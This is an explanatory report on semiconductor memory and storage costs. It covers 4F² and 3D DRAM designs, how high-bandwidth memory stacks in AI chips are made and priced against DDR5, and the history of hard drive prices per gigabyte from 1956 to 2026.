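Jung and colleagues, by contrast, write that a 4F² cell can keep enough capacitance and that its upright transistor reduces the charge lost to Rowhammer. A cell that loses less charge can work with a smaller capacitor. Less noise on the bitlines would also allow a smaller capacitor, because the sense amplifier could read a weaker signal. SK hynix has added shields between the bitlines to reduce this noise, according to the VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026). The disagreement is over whether these improvements allow capacitors small enough to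 fit, and only the DRAM makers have the data to settle it.

Micron's objection is weaker for a maker with wider lines. According to Asianet Newsable's *Micron Says Rival DRAM Design Has 'Fundamental Problems'*, DeBoer said Micron could build 4F² DRAM on older nodes, though at higher cost, and that the fundamental problems arise at the leading edge. CXMT has wider lines because export controls keep it from buying EUV equipment. Its current process has an F of about 16 nanometres, which would give a 4F² cell a nominal area of 1,024 square nanometres. A 6F² cell with an F of 13 nanometres has almost the same area. The new layout could therefore let CXMT catch up with cells like Samsung's 1b without finer lines.

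### What each maker has shown

By mid-October 2026, no maker had brought a 4F² DRAM product to market. The evidence consists of research papers, press reports and one announced product.

| Maker | 4F² cells shown so far | Plans for 4F² | 3D DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 16-gigabit chip design in a February 2026 paper; a working sub-10 nm die, according to press reports | Reported target of 2028, now in doubt | 16 layers in a June 2026 paper |
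| SK hynix | Cells that read and write, in a June 2026 paper | On its roadmap, with no production date | On its roadmap, with no production date |
| Micron | Two decades of internal research | Abandoned | Two generations in development, with no launch date |
| CXMT | 8-gigabit research array in 2023 | Server module announced for the end of 2026 | No announced product |

According to the Korean outlet The Elec, cited in TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Produces Sub-10nm 10a DRAM Working Die Using 4F Square, VCT* (2026), Samsung processed wafers on a new node, 10a, in March 2026 and found a working die. Industry experts estimate the line width at 9.5–9.7 nanometres. Samsung reportedly planned to test quality in 2027, move the process to its production lines in 2028, keep 4F² for three nodes, and then switch to 3D DRAM. Samsung has announced no date, and Tom's Hardware notes later Korean reports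 that it has split the vertical-transistor version into a separate project without a timeline. A single working die proves that the design can function, but not how many dies on a wafer work or what they cost.

SK hynix's design needs a second wafer made with a logic process, and TrendForce reports that the company has no suitable logic line of its own. It would have to build one or pay another manufacturer. For now it is concentrating on shrinking 6F² cells, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China could gain ground as DRAM makers redesign memory cells*.

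CXMT's announcement is the closest to a commercial product, but the company has not disclosed the module's speed, capacity or process node. The Korea Times' *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance* (2026) reports that yields, customer approvals and shipments are also unconfirmed. According to Korean reports cited by Tom's Hardware, the first products may use 4F² only in part. Even a successful launch wouldn't show that the new cell is cheaper, because at the shortage prices of 2026 a maker could profit from a chip that costs far more to produce than an ordinary one.

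Kwon Seok-joon, a professor of chemical engineering at Sungkyunkwan University, told Korea JoongAng Daily that he expects the first 4F² products around 2027. He expects volume production at a competitive cost no earlier than 2029 or 2030.

Micron plans to start mass production of its next 6F² node, 1-delta, in the second half of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Micron details ambitious DRAM and NAND roadmap* puts the expected gain in bit density in the mid-20s percent. Switching to 4F² without bonding would increase the density of a whole chip by about the same amount, so Micron may lose little by keeping 6F² for another node.

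### How stacking worked for flash

Flash memory already had 4F² cells, so its makers had no better single-layer layout to move to and could only print finer lines or add layers.

Building memory layers one at a time saves little money, because each layer needs its own printing and etching. Flash makers cut this cost by depositing a tall stack of plain films, etching deep holes through all of them at once, and lining the holes with materials that store charge and carry current. A cell forms wherever a hole passes through a film that serves as a wordline. Adding layers requires more deposition and a deeper etch, but not another round of fine printing for each layer.

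Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shared steps cost $1,500 per wafer and each layer adds $10. A wafer with 50 layers costs $2,000, or $40 per layer. With 100 layers it costs $2,500, or $25 per layer, and with 200 it costs $3,500, or $17.50 per layer. If every layer holds the same number of bits, the cost per bit falls in the same proportion. The savings shrink as the stack grows because each layer still adds $10.

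Stacking also let flash makers go back to wider lines. Patel and colleagues note that F is now much larger for flash cells than for DRAM cells. Jung and colleagues say the most advanced flash has 300–400 layers, and Samsung (2026) has since presented flash with more than 400.

The holes can't keep getting deeper, because in very tall stacks the current through each cell weakens and the wafer starts to warp. Kioxia and Sandisk have bonded together two wafers of cells, each with 218 layers, as a step towards more than 1,000 layers, according to the VLSI Symposium. But each bonded wafer needs its own holes, so the saving from a shared etch applies only within each wafer.

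The effect on cost per bit is harder to measure than the effect on density because no established public record of makers' costs exists. Ma and Patterson write that flash capacity continues to double every three years. If that came entirely from denser wafers, and each wafer cost the same to process, the cost per bit would fall by 21% a year. Taller stacks cost more, so the real decline was probably slower. Even 21% is well below the 36–37% a year of DRAM's best decades.

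### Why DRAM is harder to stack

A flash cell stores charge in the lining of the hole, while a DRAM cell needs a separate capacitor with a large surface. In 3D DRAM the capacitor lies on its side to keep each layer thin, but its length takes up space on the chip.

For example, the capacitor in the previous section needed about 110,000 square nanometres of surface. A horizontal bar 50 nanometres wide and 20 thick has a perimeter of 140 nanometres, so it would have to be about 790 nanometres long. It would cover more than 39,000 square nanometres of the chip, or 32 times the area of Samsung's whole 1b cell. A stack of such bars would need 32 layers to match the density of the ordinary chip, even before allowing room for transistors. Jung and colleagues cite a similar estimate, that 3D DRAM needs at least 30 layers to match 1b.

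Samsung's June 2026 prototype has 16 layers, with horizontal capacitors and the surrounding circuits on a separate wafer. Jung and colleagues give five layers as the most any maker had shown, and say it would take about 30 to match ordinary DRAM. I-Connect007's *Samsung Reportedly Achieves Technical Breakthrough, Stacking 3D DRAM to 16 Layers* reports a hoped-for threefold gain in capacity per area. If 30 layers only match ordinary DRAM, that gain would take about 90 layers, unless each cell also gets smaller.

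A second difficulty is that every layer needs transistors that leak less than about 0.1 picoamperes. The wafer's silicon is a nearly perfect crystal, but films deposited above it usually have more defects, which let charge escape. A different channel material could help. The Elec reports that Samsung chose indium gallium zinc oxide instead of silicon for its 4F² cells because the oxide leaks less. DRAM also needs faster transistors than flash, because its reads are expected to take tens of nanoseconds rather than the microseconds that flash takes.

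Makers can still etch through many layers of DRAM at once, but they then have to form a transistor and a capacitor inside every layer by working sideways from the etched openings. This is much more complicated than lining a hole.

### How much a stacked wafer may cost

Dividing the cost per bit of a stacked wafer by that of an ordinary one gives

**new cost per bit / old cost per bit = wafer cost ratio / (bits per wafer ratio × yield ratio)**

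Each ratio is the new value divided by the old one. If stacking doubles the number of bits and the yield stays the same, the cost per bit falls as long as the wafer costs less than twice as much as before. For the hypothetical $3,000 wafer from the first section, the limit is $6,000. If the yield drops from 90% to 75%, the limit falls to 3,000 × 2 × 0.75 / 0.90, or $5,000.

| Cost of the stacked wafer | Change in cost per bit at 90% yield | Change in cost per bit at 75% yield |
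|---|---|---|
| $3,750 | −37.5% | −25% |
| $4,500 | −25% | −10% |
| $5,250 | −12.5% | +5% |
| $6,000 | 0% | +20% |

If a stacked chip needs 30 layers to hold as many bits as an ordinary chip, it needs about 60 to hold twice as many. At the $6,000 limit, the maker could then spend an average of $100 per layer, including the wafer, surrounding circuits and bonding.

Nobody outside the companies can say whether that is achievable. In 2025, *The Future of Memory* described the cost of 3D DRAM as unknown, and there is still no established public figure. Micron has not set a launch date. DeBoer describes 3D DRAM in Tom's Hardware's *Micron plans to use wafer bonding and High-NA EUV for next-gen DRAM* as a parallel project whose timing will depend on cost, complexity and performance.

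Even if the switch succeeds, DRAM might not get cheaper as fast as it once did. If DRAM makers doubled the bits per wafer every three years, roughly as flash makers have done with capacity, the cost per bit would fall by 21% a year at a constant wafer cost. If each doubling also made the wafer 50% more expensive, the cost per bit would fall by only 9% a year, close to the 8% a year by which prices fell from 2012 to 2022. Kwon expects the first 3D DRAM products in the early 2030s, so stacking is unlikely to make DRAM much cheaper before then.

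## High-bandwidth memory in AI chips

AI chips already use a form of stacked DRAM called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Makers stack 8 to 16 ordinary flat DRAM dies and wire them together. This differs from building many layers of cells on one wafer, which might make memory cheaper. An HBM stack delivers data far faster than a standard module, but each bit takes about three times as much wafer.

### Why AI chips need so much bandwidth

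A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, don't fit in the SRAM on the logic chip, so the chip has to fetch them from memory again for every token. Ma and Patterson explain that memory therefore limits the speed of this phase, called decoding. Before decoding, the chip processes all the tokens in the user's prompt at once and uses each weight many times, so computation usually limits the speed of that phase.

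Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes. A standard DDR5 module has a bandwidth of 44.8 gigabytes per second (Ke 2026, *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs*), so reading all the weights from one module would take 1.6 seconds per token. Twelve modules in parallel would take 0.13 seconds. Eight stacks of HBM4, the newest generation, can deliver up to 16,400 gigabytes per second, which would cut the time to about 0.004 seconds, or about 234 tokens per second.

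Even then, most of the chip's computing power would go unused. Each 8-bit weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is two operations per byte. A hypothetical chip that performs 5,000 trillion operations per second and reads 10 trillion bytes per second could do 500 operations per byte, so serving one user would use only 0.4% of its computing power. Serving 250 users together would use each fetched weight 250 times, which would keep the chip fully busy if it only had to read weights. But it also has to read each user's key-value cache, which stores data about the conversation so far and grows with the length of the text.

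Bandwidth is also growing more slowly than computing power. TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026) reports an estimate by Micron's Raghu Sriramaneni that AI chips' computing performance triples every two years, while HBM bandwidth less than doubles. Ma and Patterson's figures support the bandwidth estimate. The maximum for one stack rose from 819 gigabytes per second in 2022 to 2,048 in 2026, or about 1.6-fold every two years.

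### How a stack delivers data faster

Bandwidth is the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each wire:

**bandwidth in gigabytes per second = data wires × gigabits per second per wire / 8**

| Memory | Data wires | Gigabits per second per wire | Gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5-5600 module | 64 | 5.6 | 44.8 |
| HBM3 stack (2022) | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 |
| HBM3E stack (2023) | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 |
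| HBM4 stack (2026) | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 |

Most of HBM's bandwidth advantage over DDR5 comes from having more wires. An HBM4 stack has 32 times as many as a DDR5 module, and each wire carries data only 1.4 times as fast.

A circuit board has no room for thousands of wires between the memory and the processor, so the stack sits beside the compute die in the same package. TSMC's version of this packaging, CoWoS, connects them through much finer wiring than a board allows. Inside the stack, signals travel through metal-filled holes that pass through each die, called through-silicon vias. Patel and colleagues count more than 1,200 signal wires that must run through these vias. Makers grind the dies thin before stacking them, which keeps the vertical wires less than a millimetre long.

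The bottom layer of the stack is a base die, which holds no data but passes signals between the memory and the compute die. With HBM4, makers are moving the base die to a logic process, and Patel and colleagues note that SK hynix and Micron must pay an outside manufacturer to make it. Cooling also gets harder, because the bottom layers produce the most heat, which has to escape through all the layers above them.

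Stacking DRAM dies doesn't make the bits cheaper. HBM cells are much the same as DDR5 cells, with the same tall capacitors, and each die in a 12-die stack must go through the whole DRAM process. Flash makers save money by etching many layers at once, but HBM makers have no equivalent step, and they must also pay for the vias, the base die and the assembly.

### Why HBM needs three times as much wafer

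Micron's chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said in 2024 that HBM3E takes about three times the wafer supply of DDR5 for the same number of bits on the same node, according to AnandTech's *Micron Sells Out Entire HBM3E Supply for 2024, Most of 2025*. Larger dies account for much of this. Patel and colleagues write that an HBM die is twice the size of a DDR die of the same capacity, because the vias take up so much space. The rest comes from dies lost during production:

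**wafer area per good bit, relative to DDR5 = relative die size / stack yield**

If the die is twice as large, a ratio of three implies a stack yield of 67%. Small losses in each layer can lower the yield this much because one bad layer ruins the whole stack. If each layer survives assembly with probability p, the yield of a stack of n layers is pⁿ.

| Survival rate per layer | Yield, 8 dies | Yield, 12 dies | Yield, 16 dies | Wafer area per bit, 12 dies (DDR5 = 1) |
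|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 2.3 |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% | 2.5 |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% | 2.9 |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% | 3.7 |

At a 97% survival rate per layer, the maker loses 31% of its 12-die stacks, even though most of the dies in them were good. A survival rate of 96.7% per layer would result in three times the wafer area.

Makers therefore test the dies before stacking them. If 90% of the dies on a wafer worked and the maker stacked them untested, only 28% of 12-die stacks would contain no bad die, even with perfect assembly. Testing avoids most of that loss, but it can't prevent damage during assembly. HBM dies also have to meet stricter electrical and thermal standards than ordinary ones, so makers reject more of them.

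Makers don't publish their yields. In a 2024 text reposted on TechPowerUp, TrendForce put the yield of HBM3E's through-silicon vias at 40–60%. If that was the yield of complete stacks, HBM3E needed 3.3 to 5 times as much wafer area as DDR5 at the time. Some makers were still struggling with it, and Patel and colleagues called Samsung's yields shockingly poor.

Most statements of the three-to-one ratio come from Micron, which benefits when investors believe that supply is tight, but a separate estimate is similar. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM took 18% of the three largest makers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2025 but supplied 8% of all DRAM bits. The other 82% of wafers supplied 92% of the bits, so HBM used (18/8) / (82/92) = 2.5 times as much wafer per bit as other DRAM. TrendForce's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 both give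 a ratio of about 2.9. Some of that other DRAM is made on older, less dense nodes, so the ratio on the same node is probably higher.

S&P Global (2026) reports that the ratio was already above three and that Micron expects it to increase with each generation. HBM4 has twice as many data wires, which makes the die larger, and taller stacks would lower the yield unless assembly improved.

### Did HBM get more expensive while DDR got cheaper?

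Ma and Patterson estimate that the price of HBM rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, or 16% a year, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. DDR4's price per gigabyte fell 46% over the three years to 2025, or 19% a year. At those rates, HBM's price per gigabyte doubled relative to DDR4's in two years. Ma and Patterson attribute HBM's rise to the difficulty of making taller stacks from denser dies, and they expect the two prices to keep diverging after the 2026 shortage ends.

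The HBM figure is uncertain. It comes from a 2024 Citi Research report, so the 2025 price must have been a forecast. Stanford's DAM project warns that makers sell HBM only under confidential contracts and that there is no public spot market, so analysts' estimates are the only price series. The DDR4 figure comes from McCallum's list, so the comparison is between shop prices and an analyst's estimate of contract prices. Three years is also a short period for a market with such large price swings.

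Other evidence does suggest the gap widened. In September 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that HBM cost at least three times as much per gigabyte as DDR5. By the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E cost more than four times as much, according to TrendForce. But a price four times DDR5's for three times the wafer area could include a large profit, and Patel and colleagues called HBM3E the highest-margin product the memory industry had ever had. Some of the rise before 2025 therefore probably came from higher profits, which more competition could reduce.

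### Memory's share of an AI chip's components

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch used company accounts, suppliers' filings and analysts' reports to estimate the cost of four groups of components in each chip designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon. It then multiplied those costs by the number of chips produced.

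| Component | Share, 1Q 2024 | Share, 4Q 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Logic dies | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
| Other parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

The ranges in brackets show how each share changes when that component's cost moves across its 90% confidence interval and the other costs stay at their central estimates. Memory's two ranges don't overlap. They would overlap (42–62% and 54–73%) if memory's cost were at one extreme and every other cost at the opposite one, but that is unlikely. An error that affects both dates in the same way, such as consistently overestimating HBM prices, would mostly cancel out of the change. The rise is probably real, though it could be a few percentage points larger or smaller than 11. Patel and colleagues estimated similar shares in 2024, at over 50% for Nvidia's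 H100 and over 60% for its Blackwell generation.

Memory spending can grow because each chip has more gigabytes or because each gigabyte costs more:

**memory cost per chip = gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte**

Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Its B300, from 2025, has 288 gigabytes, 3.6 times as much, in eight stacks of 12 dies with 3 gigabytes per die. If the price per gigabyte also rose 1.35-fold, as Ma and Patterson estimate, the memory cost per chip rose 4.9-fold, mostly because each chip has more memory.

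Price matters more for memory's share of spending, because spending on the other components grew too. The B300, for example, has two large pieces of logic silicon where the H100 has one. For every dollar spent on other components, designers spent $1.08 on memory in early 2024 and $1.70 in late 2025, an increase of 57%. At Ma and Patterson's rate, the price per gigabyte would have risen by 30% over those seven quarters. The amount of memory per dollar of other spending would then have risen by about 20%. This split depends on the price estimate. If HBM prices stayed flat, extra memory explains the whole increase.

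AI chips are still gaining memory. TrendForce expects the chips that companies such as Google design for themselves to have 216 or 288 gigabytes in 2026, up from 96 or 192. It expected Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to have 384 gigabytes per GPU in 2027, but Nvidia reportedly now plans to use shorter memory stacks.

These are shares of component cost, not of a chip's selling price. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* puts total component spending in 2025 at about $53 billion, while buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of that year alone. The difference includes the chip designers' profits and research costs. Component cost is what the designers pay, so it includes the profits of the memory makers and TSMC.

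Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chip's components cost $10,000, including $6,300 for HBM, and the chip sells for $40,000. If the price of HBM doubles, the extra $6,300 raises the component cost by 63%, but it raises the selling price by only 16% if the designer passes on just that amount. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Eyes More Than 15% Price Hikes for Vera Rubin* (2026), Nvidia plans to raise prices for its AI servers by more than 15% in early 2027. Those servers also contain ordinary DRAM, so HBM isn't the only reason for the increase.

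### How DDR5 became more profitable than HBM

HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5, so it earns more revenue per wafer only when its price per gigabyte is more than about three times that of DDR5. In mid-2025 it was four to five times as high. If server DDR5 prices then rose as fast as conventional DRAM prices overall (45–50% in the last quarter of 2025 and 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026) and HBM prices did not change, the ratio fell to 2.7–3.4 by the end of 2025 and 1.3–1.8 by March 2026. This matches TrendForce's estimate that server DDR5 modules overtook HBM in revenue per wafer and profitability in the first quarter of 2026.

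HBM prices lagged because makers negotiate them a year at a time. According to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025), Nvidia opened talks for 2026 in May 2025, when buyers had the stronger position, and early prices came out well below those of 2025. After DDR5 prices rose sharply, the makers renegotiated some of these contracts, and by December TrendForce expected HBM3E prices to rise slightly in 2026. Epoch AI writes instead that HBM prices spiked in early 2026. A spike is hard to reconcile with The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026), which puts Samsung's HBM3E at about $1.50 per gigabit, or $12 per gigabyte, in October 2026.

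The catch-up is coming with HBM4 and the 2027 contracts. Samsung reportedly asked for a price in the mid-to-high $4 range per gigabit, or at least $36 per gigabyte. According to 박 (2026), *“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*, the investment bank Cantor heard at a trade show in August that SK hynix had agreed on $32 per gigabyte with Nvidia, $36 with Broadcom and $40 with AMD. A week after Cantor's report, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described the 2027 talks as unresolved, so these prices are best treated as rumours.

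Price forecasts rose as the talks went on. In August the bank UBS expected the average HBM price to rise by about 79% in 2027, according to TrendForce (2026). By the end of September TrendForce itself forecast a 121% rise, partly because more of the memory sold will be HBM4 or newer.

Higher production costs explain little of this. Before the shortage, TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025) predicted that harder manufacturing would add somewhat more than 30% to the price. That would take HBM from $12 per gigabyte to about $16, not to $32 or $40. The price per unit of bandwidth rises less than the price per gigabyte, because an HBM4 stack can deliver 1.6 times as much data per second as an HBM3E stack. For stacks of equal capacity, a price of $32 per gigabyte is a 2.7-fold rise per gigabyte but only about a 1.6-fold rise per unit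 of bandwidth.

Scarcity is also changing the height of the stacks. SK hynix said in October 2026 that some customers were switching from 12-die to 8-die stacks to get more stacks from the same total capacity (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Each stack has the same number of data wires however many dies it contains. Ninety-six dies can make 8 stacks of 12 or 12 stacks of 8, and the shorter stacks provide 50% more total bandwidth, or enough stacks for 50% more chips. Shorter stacks should also have a higher yield. If each layer has a 97% chance of surviving, the yield is 78% for 8-die stacks and 69% for 12-die stacks.

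Even at the new prices, HBM may not earn more per wafer than DDR5. If HBM3E also cost about $12 per gigabyte in mid-2025, server DDR5 cost $2.40–3.00. If DDR5 now costs 5.0 to 5.7 times as much, its price is $12–17, and HBM would have to sell for $36–51 to match its revenue per wafer. SK hynix's finance chief Kim Woo-hyun said the company had agreed on prices for 2027 and that the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM would narrow, though he didn't say it would close, as 박 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*.

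Makers can use the same factories for DDR5 and HBM, so a fall in DDR5 prices would eventually lower HBM prices too. If DDR5 returned to $3 per gigabyte, HBM would need to sell for only about $9 per gigabyte, plus the cost of the base die and assembly, to be worth making. Its price couldn't stay much below that for long, because makers would switch wafers back to DDR5. HBM can become much cheaper when the shortage ends, but after that its cost per gigabyte will probably fall no faster than that of ordinary DRAM unless makers reduce the wafer area it needs.

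## Hard drive prices from 1956 to 2026

Hard drive prices fell about as fast as DRAM prices for three decades, and then both declines slowed at about the same time. From 1980 to 2011, the price of a gigabyte of hard drive storage fell by about 39% a year, slightly faster than DRAM. It fell by about 10% a year from 2011 to mid-2025, then roughly doubled by the summer of 2026.

### The long decline

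AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* (2015) estimates that the price of storing a gigabyte fell by thirteen powers of ten between 1955 and 2015, or about 39% a year (tenfold every 4.6 years). But the estimate comes from a chart of several kinds of storage, based mostly on McCallum's lists. The chart probably starts with transistor memory and ends with disk, because McCallum's oldest entry, the transistor memory at $411 billion per gigabyte, is thirteen powers of ten above the $0.03 that a gigabyte of disk cost in 2015.

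The first hard drive, in IBM's 305 RAMAC computer of 1956, held about 5 megabytes. GetUSB.info's *How Much Memory Prices Have Dropped*, a vendor's blog post, puts its price at roughly $10,000 per megabyte, or $10 million per gigabyte. By 2015, the price per gigabyte had fallen by 8.5 powers of ten, or tenfold about every seven years.

The rate of 4.6 years does hold for hard drives from 1985 to 2015, according to a second chart that AI Impacts used. Individual prices also show that the fast decline began around 1980. The table's 1980 price comes from RDocumentation's *Hard Drive Cost per GB*, and its 1990 and 2007 prices come from DigiPen's *Cost Comparisons*. The 2011 and 2022 prices are what the online backup company Backblaze paid.

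| Date | Price per gigabyte | Type of price | Fall per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | $10,000,000 | IBM's first drive | – |
| 1980 | $213,000 | Median retail price | 15% |
| 1990 | $5,000 | One 200-megabyte drive | 31% |
| November 2007 | $0.20 | Approximate market price | 44% |
| September 2011 | $0.044 | Backblaze's purchase price | 33% |
| May 2015 | $0.032 | McCallum's cheapest offer | 9% |
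| November 2022 | $0.0144 | Backblaze's purchase price | 10% |
| Mid-2025 | $0.0104 | 24-terabyte drive on sale | 12% |

The early prices are uncertain. For 1981, RDocumentation lists $295,000 per gigabyte, while Backblaze has published both around $500,000 and over $1 million. The choice of starting price has little effect on the average decline from 1981 to 2011, which is 41% a year from the lowest of these prices and 43% from the highest. The rates in the last three rows cover much shorter periods and mix different kinds of price, so the differences between them mean little.

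### Kryder's law and the forecast for 2020

Most of the price decline came from increases in areal density, the number of bits per unit of disk surface. Areal density rose from about 100 megabits per square inch around 1990 to 110 gigabits in 2005, or roughly 60% a year. In 2005 *Scientific American* named this growth Kryder's law, after Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the drive maker Seagate. Like the original Moore's law, it describes density rather than price.

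In 2009 Kryder and Chang Soo Kim projected that if density kept growing by about 40% a year, a 2.5-inch drive, the size used in laptops, would hold about 40 terabytes on two platters (the spinning disks) by 2020. It would cost about $40, or about $1 per terabyte.

The real figures fell short by a factor of about 20 in both density and price. An analyst at the research firm Trendfocus told TechTarget that drive makers were moving to nine platters to reach 16 and 18 terabytes in 2020. That is at most 2 terabytes per platter, on 3.5-inch platters with about twice the area. McCallum's cheapest price was $19 per terabyte in mid-2019 and had hardly fallen by late 2020, according to *Storage prices have sort of stopped dropping*. Even the 40-terabyte drive that Western Digital planned for 2026 needed 11 of the larger platters.

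The forecast assumed that platter capacity would grow 40% a year, but growth soon fell below that rate. A 2.5-inch platter held about 0.3 terabytes in 2009 and 0.6 in 2014, an increase of 15% a year. The forecast of 20 terabytes per platter by 2020 was also higher than its assumed rate implied. Starting from 0.3 terabytes, growth of 40% a year gives about 12 terabytes by 2020.

### The Thai floods and the lasting slowdown

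In the second half of 2011, floods in Thailand cut hard drive production. In September Backblaze could buy a 3-terabyte Hitachi drive for about $130. By November the same drive cost $249, according to Backblaze's *Farming Hard Drives*, and was hard to find. Backblaze asked friends, relatives and customers to buy drives for it, and took some drives out of external models, which had become cheaper than internal ones.

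The shortage lasted much longer than the three months to a year that industry analysts had predicted. De Maesschalck (2012) reported in *Compared* that desktop drives still cost 35% more in November 2012 than in October 2011. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte didn't return to its previous low of $0.044 until September 2013.

If the floods had been the only cause of the slowdown, prices would eventually have returned to their earlier trend. A return to the pre-flood price still left them well above that trend, because two more years at the earlier rate would have cut the price by almost two thirds. The next table extends a 39% annual decline from September 2011 and compares it with actual drive prices.

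| Date | Actual price per terabyte | Price at the earlier rate | Actual price divided by trend price |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | $44 | $44 | 1 |
| September 2013 | $44 | $16 | 2.7 |
| May 2015 | $32 | $7.00 | 4.5 |
| November 2022 | $14.40 | $0.16 | 88 |
| Mid-2025 | $10.40 | $0.05 | 230 |

The gap kept growing long after the factories had recovered, so the floods can't explain most of it. Its size depends on the trend used, because prices had already begun to fall more slowly before the floods. Klein (2017), in *HDD Cost/GB Calculated on 75,000 Drives*, reports that Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell 45% between January 2009 and January 2011, or 26% a year. The price in mid-2025 was still 14 times what it would have been if prices had kept falling at that slower rate.

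The floods explain why prices looked almost flat for a while. AI Impacts wrote in 2015 that prices had not dropped substantially since 2011, and for two of those four years the market was recovering from the floods. Once it had recovered, prices fell again, but only about half as fast as before. Klein found that they fell 26% between January 2015 and January 2017, or 14% a year. Density growth had slowed because smaller magnetic bits were becoming too unstable to hold data.

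For the whole period, the price fell from $0.044 per gigabyte in September 2011 to $0.0104 in mid-2025, when Tom's Hardware's *Store all the things for less with this $10-per-terabyte deal* reported a new 24-terabyte Seagate drive on sale for $249. The annual decline works out to 10%:

**1 − (0.0104 / 0.044)^(1/13.75) = 0.10**

At that rate, prices take 22 years to fall tenfold instead of 4.6. The starting price is from just before the floods, so the shortage doesn't distort it. The comparison is between a company's bulk purchases and a temporary shop offer, but using the drive's list price of $299 only changes the rate to 9%.

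Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* reports that the company's cost per gigabyte fell by 0.52% a month from January 2009 to November 2022. That figure is the total decline of 87% divided by the number of months. A forecast needs the compound rate, which is about 1.2% a month or 14% a year. The annual rate is higher than 10% because the period includes the years before the floods, when the cost fell faster.

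The same article forecast a price of one cent per gigabyte by mid-2025, with drives of 22 or 24 terabytes. This was far more accurate than Kryder's projection. TechRadar's *$0.01/Gigabyte* (2025) reported that the 24-terabyte drive reached $239.99, almost exactly a cent per gigabyte, on Black Friday that year. Backblaze had meant a stable price rather than a sale price, so its forecast was slightly too optimistic.

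### Why the price depends on density

Every hard drive needs a motor, a case, a moving arm and a circuit board, and these cost much the same whether the drive holds 1 terabyte or 20. In December 2020 a new drive cost about $40 at any capacity from 250 gigabytes to 1 terabyte, according to *Storage prices have sort of stopped dropping*. A gigabyte therefore cost four times as much on the smallest of these drives as on the largest.

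The cost per terabyte of a drive is

**(fixed cost + platters × cost per platter) / (platters × terabytes per platter)**

where the cost per platter includes the heads that read and write its two sides. Makers can raise capacity by adding platters or by storing more on each one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fixed parts cost $60 and each platter with its heads costs $12.

| Design | Capacity | Cost of the drive | Cost per terabyte |
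|---|---|---|---|
| 10 platters of 2 TB | 20 TB | $180 | $9.00 |
| 11 platters of 2 TB | 22 TB | $192 | $8.73 |
| 10 platters of 2.2 TB | 22 TB | $180 | $8.18 |
| 20 platters of 2 TB | 40 TB | $300 | $7.50 |
| 10 platters of 4 TB | 40 TB | $180 | $4.50 |

In this example, adding an eleventh platter lowers the cost per terabyte by 3%, while raising density enough to get the same capacity lowers it by 9%. Doubling the number of platters lowers it by 17%, and doubling density lowers it by 50%. Extra platters can never bring the cost below $6 per terabyte, because each 2-terabyte platter costs $12. The standard case size also limits how many platters a drive can hold.

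Denser platters may cost more, which would reduce the saving. HAMR, the newest recording method, heats the disk with a laser as it writes. If the laser and a more expensive disk raised the cost per platter from $12 to $18, the last drive in the table would cost $6.00 per terabyte instead of $4.50.

Drive makers have achieved much of their recent growth in capacity by adding platters. Toshiba's 28-terabyte drive has 11 platters, according to Tom's Hardware's *High-capacity HDD roadmap*, so each holds about 2.5 terabytes. The drive holds 56% more than an 18-terabyte drive from 2020 because it has 22% more platters and each stores 27% more data. Toshiba plans to use up to 12 platters, and Western Digital up to 14.

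*Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (Rosenthal, 2025) reports that IBM researchers measured areal density growth of 8% a year. If the cost of a drive stayed the same, this would lower the cost per terabyte by 7% a year. Prices fell by 10%, and extra platters could explain some of the difference.

### Fewer makers and different customers

The fixed cost also explains why hard drives have disappeared from most PCs. A flash drive has no motor or moving arm, so makers can sell a small one cheaply, while even a very small hard drive needs both parts. As flash got cheaper, it became the better choice for anyone who needed only a few hundred gigabytes. Hard drives kept their price advantage at large capacities, where the fixed cost is spread over many terabytes.

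Makers shipped about 650 million hard drives in 2010. In the year to March 2025 they shipped 125 million, according to estimates by the motor supplier Nidec, reported by Tom's Hardware. Over 60% of these were nearline drives, high-capacity models that data centres use for data they need quickly but don't read constantly. Cloud customers provided 89% of Western Digital's revenue and consumers 5%, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 시대, HDD도 부족하다... 고용량 제품 가격 급등*.

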